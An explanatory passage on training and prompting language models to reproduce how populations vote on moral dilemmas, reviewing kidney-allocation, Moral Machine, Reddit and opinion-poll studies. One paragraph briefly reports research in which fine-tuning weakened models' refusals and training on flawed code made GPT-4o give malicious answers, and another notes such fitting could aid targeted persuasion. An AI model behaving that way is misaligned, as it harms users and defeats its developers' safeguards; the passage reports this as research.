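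A classifier trained on dilemmas also has to score a kind of text it hasn't seen. GroupNet learned from short questions answered "yes" or "no", while a chatbot's reply may run to five paragraphs and recommend talking to the friend first. The developer can have a language model summarise each reply as a short action, such as "advising a worker to report a friend who stole from the till", but a bad summary can produce a bad score. It is safer to collect people's judgements of some actual replies and train on those.

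When bad replies are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more acceptable replies than bad ones. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's drafts contain advice nearly everyone would reject, and the filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. In 1,000 drafts, it will flag 9 bad ones and 99 acceptable ones. These mistakes do little harm if the chatbot can write another draft. But if the wrongly flagged drafts are mostly about poor or homeless people, as Delphi's errors suggest they might be, poor and homeless users will get fewer useful answers than everyone else.

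Picking the highest score has a different weakness, which gets worse as the number of drafts grows. Suppose one draft in fifty is bad advice that the classifier mistakenly scores above all the good drafts. A chatbot that writes a single draft will output such advice 2% of the time. If the program picks the highest-scoring of four drafts, this rises to about 8%, and with fifty drafts, to about 64%. The developer can reduce this risk by comparing only a few drafts at a time. She should also have people regularly read the winning replies, because the classifier's worst mistakes will be concentrated there.

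## Fine-tuning the language model itself

Fine-tuning trains the language model itself on people's choices, unlike a small classifier, which can score the model's replies but doesn't change the model. Researchers have fine-tuned models on choices between kidney patients, verdicts on Reddit quarrels and answers to opinion polls, mostly using open models that stronger ones have since replaced.

### Turning a vote into a training example

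The developer writes each recorded choice as a prompt and an answer. For the theft dilemma, the prompt describes the situation, lists "A. Report the friend" and "B. Don't report the friend", and asks for a letter. The answer is "A" if the respondent chose to report the friend and "B" if not. Training then uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and each example changes the weights slightly to make the recorded letter more probable after that prompt.

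In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues used LoRA with added matrices 32 numbers wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, this trains 1.6% as many numbers as training the full grid would. They went through their training data once.

To get a prediction, the developer gives the trained model a new dilemma and reads the probabilities of "A" and "B". If these are 0.55 and 0.30, the remaining 0.15 belongs to other text that could come next, such as "The". Dividing 0.55 by the sum of the two, 0.85, gives a predicted vote share of 65% for option A. The developer should also list "report" second in half of the training examples, or the model may learn to favour one letter.

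### Single votes, vote shares and pairs of answers

As with a classifier, the developer can train on all hundred votes or on a single example whose target is the vote shares, with KL divergence as the loss. Both methods push the probability of "A" towards 0.62, so the choice is mainly practical.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with training on the most common answer alone. Their training data came from the SubPOP dataset and covered 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They trained Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, to predict how a named group, such as people living in the South, answered each question, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. They measured error using the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's answers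 into people's, multiplied by how far it would have to move along a scale such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". With two options, this equals the difference between the model's and people's shares for either option.

| Training target | Distance on other Pew questions | Distance on a different survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 single answers per question, in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
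| 100 single answers per question, in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

A program that assigns equal probability to every option scores 0.178 and 0.208, so training on the most common answer achieved very little. This is the clearest evidence so far for keeping the minority's votes in a language model's training data. Training on single answers worked nearly as well as training on exact shares but required 50 or 100 times as many examples.

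Pairs of answers suit longer replies, where there is no letter to predict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains a prompt, the answer that somebody preferred (w) and the one they rejected (l). The loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a number the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so with three or more options it can produce the same Borda-like rankings.

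A small β exaggerates majorities, as does optimizing hard against a reward model. Suppose the original model is evenly split on the theft dilemma, and the developer trains it on 62 pairs that prefer "report" and 38 that prefer the opposite. The loss is smallest when β times the log-odds of "report" equals log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. With β = 1, the model then answers "report" 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds are 4.9 and it answers "report" 99% of the time. Real training often stops before this point, but a small β is still a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to reproduce the split.

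### What models chose before training

Dickerson and colleagues began by testing nine models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The first 14 cases came from McElfresh and colleagues and varied the patients' age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

People picked the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Among the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's case-by-case results indicate that "less popular" means less popular with that same model, so a model with a low figure answers consistently but doesn't necessarily agree with people. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependants, while most people chose the one with more. More random sampling didn't produce a human-like spread of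 answers. At twice the default temperature, the setting that controls randomness, GPT-4o still chose the same patient every time in 12 of the 14 cases.

In a second experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The models agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank often and had cancer in remission.

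The third set of cases came from Boerstler and colleagues' work on unstable preferences. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. In several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. The models often treated a patient's serious crimes as more important than child dependants or drinking. They also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list.

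Offering the models a coin flip made little difference, because they seldom used it. Dickerson and colleagues tried other wordings, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still nearly always picked a patient.

### Training on 3,960 kidney choices

For the training experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used the answers of 132 people, who had each judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. They used 30 of each person's answers for training (3,960 in total) and the other 10 for testing (1,320). They fine-tuned four open models on individual votes, trained a decision tree and a small neural network on the same choices, and repeated everything with data in which people could flip a coin.

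| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |

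All four language models started only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and all improved by at least 15 percentage points. Qwen-3-14B improved most. It finished level with the neural network and just below the decision tree, though with 1,320 test answers a one-point gap could easily be chance. Larger models did not always do better. Gemma-3-27B has almost twice as many weights as Qwen-3-14B but finished more than four points behind it.

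It is unclear how close these scores are to the accuracy ceiling, because each person judged a different set of pairs. The ceiling is about 83% for the 14 shared cases, but people may disagree more or less on random pairs. The trained models did pick up the main patterns, choosing the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependants about as often as people did.

The four models did much worse with indecision. None flipped a coin before training, and all did so fairly often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate, and suggest training them explicitly on the distribution of people's choices.

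If people flip a coin in 30% of cases, roughly the rate in McElfresh and colleagues' smaller experiment, a model that flips at random will be wrong about 70% of the times it flips. The trained models may have been only slightly better than that. But the test was harsh, because the researchers compared each coin flip with a single person's answer. Even a model that predicted exactly how many people were undecided would often flip when that person didn't. Collecting many people's answers to the same cases would show whether the models flipped coins in the cases where people were most often undecided.

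### What the tie with a decision tree means

The decision tree predicts each choice using at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether patient A is under 50. It trains in moments on an ordinary laptop, and anyone can read it in full. Qwen-3-14B, by contrast, has about 14 billion weights, and the researchers ran it on a data-centre chip. The tree is the better tool for a developer who only needs to predict choices between patients described by three features.

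The tie shows that a language model can learn from sentences what the tree learns from a table of numbers. It doesn't rule out that a language model could do more, because each case comes down to six numbers, which left the model little chance to use its general knowledge of illness, work and family life. A more revealing experiment would train both on age, drinking and dependants, then test them on a patient who is a nurse or who has already waited ten years. The tree can't use such a fact, while a language model might handle it well or ignore it. Dickerson and colleagues' study doesn't settle which, because its test cases came from the same 132 people and used the same three features.

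They also tried to predict individuals' decisions without training the language models. They put 20 of a person's earlier decisions in the prompt and asked eight models to answer 20 more cases as that person would. With two options, accuracy rose for four models and fell for the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 58.47% to 64.24%, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 59.94% to 54.36%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76.56%, and a small neural network reached 82.44%. Twenty decisions are therefore quite useful for predicting a person's other decisions, but the language models of the time couldn't use them well. The 82.44% is also about six points above the small network's best result for the group, which suggests that much of the group models' error came from real disagreement between people.

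### Reddit verdicts and written replies

The kidney cases are unusually tidy. The two Scruples datasets, by contrast, contain cases from ordinary life, and Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) used them in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion weights with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. They then used cross-entropy to compare the models' answer probabilities with people's votes.

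| Model | Pairs of actions, before | Pairs of actions, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Lower scores are better, and a program that always answers "50–50" scores 0.693. On the pairs of actions, all three models did worse than this program before fine-tuning, and only Llama did better afterwards, by a small margin. The models did better on the anecdotes, particularly Llama. GPT-4o scored 0.669 on the pairs without any fine-tuning, so the paper's results table doesn't support the abstract's claim that the fine-tuned Mistral is on a par with it. The older BERT and RoBERTa classifiers beat all of the fine-tuned models on this measure. These models are now well behind the best, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

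*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training raised agreement with people's values from 44% to 99.6%. Its dataset has 24,020 questions based on profiles of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The "values" are qualities people want in a chatbot's replies, such as creativity, fluency and factual accuracy, so the dataset contains no votes on moral dilemmas. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one reply to suit the person's stated preferences and another to go against them. Liang and colleagues trained four Llama 2 models on these pairs with LoRA and DPO.

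The 99.6% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper counts a pair as a success if training made the suitable reply more likely relative to the unsuitable one, even if the unsuitable reply remained the more likely of the two. GPT-4o also wrote every reply to the same instructions, so the models may have learned to recognise deliberately bad answers. On an outside test of helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities, the four models rose only from 50–52% to 53–56%. When they wrote their own replies, just 20% to 31% were close in meaning to the suitable one. This last test is strict, since two good replies can differ a lot, but it shows that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them.

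The differences between countries also call for caution. Before any training, another model judged that GPT-4o's replies suited 97.2% of cases from Turkey and 5.6% of those from Brazil. Because the study averaged 20 people per country, Liang and colleagues rightly treat these figures as trends in their sample, not facts about nations.

### New questions and new groups

A developer already has the votes on the dilemmas in the training data, so she usually needs a model that can also answer new ones. The best evidence on whether training carries over to new questions comes from opinion polls, which mostly cover politics and society but provide far more data than any collection of moral dilemmas.

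Suh and colleagues tested four models on about 500 contentious Pew questions kept out of training. In the paper's main results table, fine-tuning reduced the distance from people's answers by 32% to 40% compared with the best result from prompting the same model (the abstract says up to 46%). For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Resampling the human respondents gives a distance of 0.031, which is about as close as a model could be expected to get, so fine-tuning closed a little under half of the gap between prompting and that limit. The improvement was similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

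The improvement varied a lot by topic. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell by two-thirds on questions about trust in science but by only a quarter on questions about guns. This may be partly because the training polls included one about Covid, scientists and religion but none mainly about guns. If a developer trains a model on votes about theft and lying, the average improvement may not apply equally to euthanasia.

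Training also improved the model's predictions for groups it had not trained on. The training data included no examples labelled by age, yet predictions for age groups improved nearly as much as those for groups in the data. To check that the model was using the group's name, Suh and colleagues compared the real answers of each education group with the model's predictions when the prompt named a different one. After training, the predictions were closest when the named group had a similar level of education, as one would expect from real people. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Predictions improved less for people whose race was recorded as "other", probably because that label covers people who have little in common.

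More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions and answers gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of them. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to about 0.07, still more than twice the human figure. No existing collection of moral dilemmas is close to that size.

Later work tries to get more out of small samples. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes a model in two stages and distinguishes two uses for it. The first is to improve the estimate for a question that some people have already answered, and the second is to predict answers to a question, or in a population, for which there are no data. In the theft dilemma, the first would help a developer who could collect only ten votes. She needs the second, which is harder,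 for the dilemmas that users will bring.

An earlier method, *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2024), adapts to a new group without changing the language model's weights. It attaches a separate small network to the language model, which turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, as BERT does in GroupNet. The small network receives 15 or 20 examples of how a group answered and predicts how the same group will answer other questions. It is trained on many groups, so it can take on a new one without further training. On average, it beat the next-best method by 7.1% on 22 American demographic groups and by 8.4% on 14 countries. The next-best method fine-tuned the language model itself and took about 4.7 times as long to train in the tests on countries. The language models used, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B, are long out of date, but the approach still suits a developer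 who has many votes from some populations and only a few from the one she cares about.

Results are less encouraging on tasks closer to moral dilemmas. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) fine-tuned two models with LoRA on people's choices about how to divide resources fairly. Phi-4-14B improved on some tasks, but it did so by giving people's most common answer regardless of whether the offered division was fair. The paper attributes this to the small size of current datasets and leaves open whether fine-tuning would work with more data.

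Training on bare verdicts may be part of the problem. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) train models to follow named moral theories rather than anyone's votes. They reward the reasoning as well as the decision, and report gains on unseen dilemmas for two of their theories. But good-looking reasoning can also mislead. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model by having it argue moral dilemmas in a tournament that the model also judged, and found that such training can make answers more consistent without improving the judgements. A more basic obstacle for group choice data is that most datasets record what people chose but not why.

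### What else the training changes

LoRA trains few parameters, but they affect everything the model does while the added matrices are in place. In *Fair Like Us?*, the other model, Gemma-3-27B, lost more than 40% of its accuracy on one group of tasks after training on human choices, even though the training and the tasks were both about fairness.

Other research shows that fine-tuning can affect a model's behavior well outside the training task. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chatbots on harmless instructions could weaken their refusals of dangerous requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Votes about kidneys or stolen money are very different from sabotaged code, and there is no particular reason to expect such dramatic effects from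 training on them. But the kidney study tested its trained models only on kidney choices, so it can't rule out smaller changes elsewhere, such as a new tendency to rank people by how much they drink.

Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chatbot version of Llama-2-7B. Before training, its predictions were much further from people's answers than equal probabilities for every option would have been, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Training reduced its distance on the Pew questions from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the 0.106 of the version without chatbot training. On the General Social Survey it remained clearly worse, at 0.148 against 0.121. A developer who wants to predict vote shares on unfamiliar questions may therefore get better results by starting from a model without chatbot training, although the resulting model would forecast people's answers rather than give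 advice.

A model trained to match votes accurately also reproduces their flaws. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method can fit a model to a group's preferences even when those preferences are harmful, and that someone could use it to write messages that are more persuasive to that group.

*CounterMoral* (2026) points out that LoRA leaves the base model unaltered, so a developer can fit a model to a particular moral outlook without making the change permanent. The developer could switch the added matrices on when a user asks what most people would say about the theft, and off when the user wants help with a letter to the manager. This limits side effects on other work, provided something reliably recognises the kind of request.

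The developer should still run the same tests before and after training, covering general ability, refusals of dangerous requests, and moral questions unlike those in her data. She should also have the model write out its advice in full, because a model trained on thousands of single-letter answers might choose "A. Report the friend" 62% of the time and still recommend talking to the friend privately whenever it answers in a paragraph.

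## Prompting a model to answer as the population would, and how this compares with training

A developer may not need to train anything, because a good prompt might be enough. For the theft dilemma, where 62 of 100 people favour reporting the friend, she could use at least six kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt asks for or contains | Example, following the dilemma |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | "Should the worker report the friend? Answer A or B." |
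| Most people's answer | "Which option would most Canadian adults choose?" |
| The split | "Out of 100 Canadian adults, how many would choose A?" |
| A persona | "You are a 58-year-old shop manager from Ontario. A or B?" |
| Past choices | Five other dilemmas, each with the option most people chose, then this one |
| A value profile | "Honesty matters most to you, then loyalty, then fairness. A or B?" |

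A good reply is "A" to the question about most people and "62" to the question about 100 adults. A persona or value profile describes only one respondent, so the developer has to ask many times with different personas or profiles and count the replies. Most published tests ask for the model's own answer, even though that request doesn't mention the population, because it is closest to what users type.

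### The model's own answer

In their Moral Machine tests, bin Ahmad and Takemoto described up to 50,000 crashes to each of 52 models and asked it to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models exaggerated some human preferences and reversed others, and their preferences also changed from version to version. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were crossing legally, with an AMCE of 0.7. Later versions had an AMCE near zero, and the human value lies in between. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured passengers over pedestrians and Gemini 1.5 Pro strongly favoured pedestrians, while people barely distinguish the two. One update brought Claude Sonnet's preferences closer to people's, and another took Claude Haiku's further away. A developer who relies on a company's hosted model could therefore get different answers to the same dilemmas after an update, even with the same prompt.

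Larger models do better on average. Takemoto fitted a power law to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion weights:

D ∝ S^−0.10,

where D is the distance between the model's AMCEs and people's, and S is the number of weights. Halving the distance would take a model 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as large. The fitted line puts a model with 10 billion weights at a distance of about 1.1, no better than choosing at random, and one with a trillion weights at about 0.7. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models, and the sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates.

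Models that reason at length before answering came closer to people, but mainly if they were small. Takemoto's equation implies a distance about 20% shorter for a model with 10 billion weights, 9% shorter for one with 100 billion, and no shorter for one with a trillion. A model's release date made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to look for a trend.

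### Personas

If the model's own answer doesn't match the population's, the developer can describe the population's members to it one at a time. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave three models 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person", and had each persona judge 10,000 crashes. They measured the distance between the AMCEs of the two personas in each pair, and between the AMCEs of the corresponding groups of real Moral Machine visitors.

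| Opposing groups | Distance between the people | Distance between GPT-4o's personas |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o misjudged which differences between groups were largest. It exaggerated the political difference fourfold and nearly missed the age difference, the largest in the human data. GPT-3.5 was worse on politics, at 0.81. GPT-4o's conservative persona favoured people of higher social status and its progressive persona favoured those of lower status, although real conservatives and progressives answered similarly. Perhaps the models learned about political groups mostly from arguments between them, since people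 rarely write online about what they have in common with the other side.

Adding a persona often made the match worse. Without one, GPT-4o was 0.85 away from visitors as a whole. With eight of the 14 personas, it was more than 0.85 away from the group it was supposed to imitate. The progressive persona, for example, was 1.16 away from real progressives.

Errors like these can cancel out in the average. Suppose half of a population is conservative and half progressive, and 64% of conservatives and 60% of progressives favour reporting the friend. If the model's conservative personas give a figure of 95% and its progressive personas 29%, the average is 62%, which matches the population even though the figure for each group is off by 31 points. A developer who uses personas should therefore check each group's figure against real answers from that group.

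### The language of the prompt

Another option is to write the prompt in the population's own language. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate 460 Moral Machine dilemmas into 107 languages. They compared the answers of 19 models with those of Moral Machine visitors from 130 countries, allowing for where each language's speakers live. They ended the prompt partway through an answer ("it should save...") so that models had little opportunity to avoid choosing.

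Very few of the models matched people's preferences well overall, and the match varied considerably between languages. But the models showed no strong sign of doing worse in languages with less training text, which is encouraging for smaller populations. The models date from 2024 or earlier and would look weak today.

A Swahili prompt won't reliably produce the answers Swahili speakers would give. A language also identifies a population only roughly. The model can't infer from a Spanish prompt alone whether the respondents live in Madrid or Mexico City, but an English prompt can name the country. The developer still has to test every language her users write in, because a model that matches Kenyans' answers in English may not do so in Swahili.

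### Naming a moral principle

Some researchers put a moral theory in the prompt. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 dilemmas from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*, in which players decide whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. Each dilemma has millions of recorded votes. The models answered once with no theory named and once under each of nine theories, from utilitarianism (do whatever has the best results overall) to loyalty to family.

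Naming fairness and equality in the prompt brought the models closest to the public, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the plain prompt and 0.82 when the prompt named utilitarianism. These differences are small. With the plain prompt, even the best models matched the majority only 59% of the time. A program that always pulled the lever would have done at least as well, because the majority pulled it in at least 16 of the 27 dilemmas. Many players probably answered for fun.

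Naming a principle in the prompt may not change the answer. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, studied this because judges who take advice from a model need it to apply the law's principles rather than its own. They gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem, and found them considerably more utilitarian than people. They then told the models to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds (some acts are wrong even if they save more lives), or by balancing the two. GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. The deontological instruction had almost no effect on GPT-4. The newest model, o3-mini, followed that instruction faithfully but did not follow the instruction to balance the two principles.

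Most people balance more than one moral theory. Many, for example, approve of diverting a trolley to save five people but not of pushing a man in front of it to save them. A prompt that names a single theory will misrepresent these people's preferences, even if the model follows that theory faithfully.

Other prompts have also had small effects. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged cases from ETHICS, which leaves out contested scenarios. Telling it to answer as a "typical reasonable adult" lowered its accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, and showing it only acceptable or only unacceptable acts as examples lowered it by 1 to 1.5 points. The role had little room to help because the model already did well on these cases, where nearly everyone agrees.

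*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the reasons that models give, using a scale from developmental psychology. Most adults are at stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order, but more than 80% of the models' replies were at stage 5 or above, where people appeal to general principles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or role-play didn't move the replies significantly towards the human pattern. So even when a prompt produces the majority answer, the model's reasons may differ from the majority's.

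### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues got the most promising prompting result, using everyday dilemmas and keeping every vote. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, along with 684,360 direct replies. Each reply gave a verdict and usually a reason.

Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might answer from a memorised post instead of judging the dilemma. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical phrases, then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as forum posts. Readers of the originals and of the retellings gave the same answers to 86% to 92% of questions about the facts, so the rewriting preserved most of the facts. The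 final Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, about 32 for each dilemma. In the published paper, "in the wrong" is the more common verdict, by 63% to 27%, but an earlier version by Russo and colleagues has the two figures reversed.

#### Plain prompts, personas and a council

Ten models from six families each judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers then compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share from people.

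| Method | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Best GPT models, plain prompt | 25 points |
| Claude models, plain prompt | 28 points |
| Personas | about 28 points |
| Council of models | 22 points |

The personas, whose ages and genders were drawn from those that forum members had mentioned, did not help. Nor did a more elaborate version that estimated each member's age, gender and politics from the other forums they posted in.

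The council drew each answer from a randomly chosen model. If six of ten models always answer "report" and four never do, the council gives that answer 60% of the time, although no single model is uncertain. The council did better than any single model, but its split reflects differences between a few companies' products, and there is no particular reason for these to mirror disagreements among people.

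All of these methods worked well where at least 90% of people agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the council was off by about 30 points and the GPT models by 34.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers grouped 3,783 expressions of value, from people and models, into 60 values such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both groups, so the models had learned which values are common but seldom used the others.

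#### Prompting with value profiles

Russo and colleagues tried to correct this with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. They counted how often people mentioned each of the 60 values in their reasons.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how common each value is, starting from the overall frequencies and letting the topic shift them moderately.
3. For each answer they needed, they drew a few values at random in proportion to these frequencies and gave each one a weight.
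4. They put this profile in the prompt and asked the model for a verdict and a reason.
5. They counted the verdicts.

For the theft dilemma, one prompt might stress honesty and responsibility while another stresses loyalty and compassion. The profiles don't include anyone's verdict. Improvement wasn't guaranteed, because a model could keep its original answer and justify it with different values.

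The average difference fell from the council's 22 points to 8, an improvement of 64.3% by the paper's calculation. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgement, gave no improvement. This suggests that the detail in the 60 values matters and that variety alone isn't enough.

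The 5-point figure is surprisingly low. If a model with exactly the right probabilities gave 32 independent answers to a dilemma that splits people evenly, chance alone would put it about seven points off on average. The size of the improvement needs checking on other data. But the method can't just be making the model answer at random. The dilemmas are spread fairly evenly between near-unanimity and an even split, so coin flips would be off by roughly 25 points on average.

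A further test used 300 dilemmas from the same forum, none of which had been used to build the list of values. The difference fell from 24 points to 11, or by 54.2%. This result is a better guide to what a developer could expect on new questions, although the value frequencies came from the same forum. The forum's users speak English and choose to judge strangers' dilemmas, so they don't represent any country's population. The method might also work less well for a population whose reasons nobody has recorded.

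Users normally see one reply rather than 32, so the researchers merged several profiles into a single answer that covers a range of views. They had 100 people compare it with an ordinary answer. The participants rated the merged answer clearly more pluralistic and about equally useful, but preferred it only 51.6% of the time.

### Small edits that change the meaning

A model that matches people's answers on a dilemma may not match them if a detail changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts. The descriptions came from a larger set on which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of each description while keeping most of its words. For example, they changed "Cut the beard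 off of a local elder to shame him" to end with "to shave him".

A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each, using a prompt that included some rated examples. One was Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

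| | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, edited acts | Average change in rating after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners lowered people's rating from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 3.8.

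The models' answers here were too stable. A developer wants a model to ignore changes of wording that preserve the meaning but respond to small ones that alter it, such as changing a story so that a friend has stolen a glance at the till instead of the money. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and shouldn't replace human participants.

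That is a fair warning about these models, but the general conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Some of the edited acts are bizarre, including closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed about them much more than about the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were also old or small models by the time of the study. A current model may well predict that people don't object to a shave. A developer could easily repeat the test by editing a few dozen of her own dilemmas this way and collecting new votes on them.

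### Adding context

Realistic details can also shift people's judgements, but they may not shift the model's in the same way. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". They added a clause that spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, vividly describes somebody's suffering, or turns a stranger into a relative. In the theft dilemma, for example, silence might save the friend's home, the friend might be sobbing in the stockroom, or the friend might be the worker's sister.

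Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules at first moved about as much as the others. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas moved in the same direction. Turning a stranger into a relative had the largest effect on them (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3 points), while for most of the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

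Agreement on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict agreement on these shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched people best on the originals, with 65% agreement when answers were classed as rule-breaking, rule-following or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, and the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.09 when a stranger became a relative. An older, much smaller model agreed on 35% of the originals but had some of the most human-like shifts. These correlations are very uncertain because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they are still a good reason to test several versions of each dilemma, since no user's situation will exactly match the developer's two-line description.

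The format of the prompt can also hide uncertainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied where the instructions appeared and whether the prompt required a fixed format. Models gave unclear verdicts mainly when no format was required. A developer who always demands "A or B" will therefore seldom see that the model might not have chosen either option if allowed, like the people who flipped a coin over the kidney patients.

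### What newer models have changed

Recent models match the majority well on fairly clear cases without special training. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of cases. They often gave different moral reasons for the same verdict, which matters little if a model is only predicting the majority's verdict but a good deal if it is giving advice.

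Where people are divided, newer models aren't reliably better. *Fair Like Us?* gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about sharing out pirate treasure, with ten answers per person. In one question, the respondent sees ten items with their values, learns which ones she gets, and says whether she finds her share acceptable.

| Model | Matches individual answers | Matches the most common answer |
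|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% |
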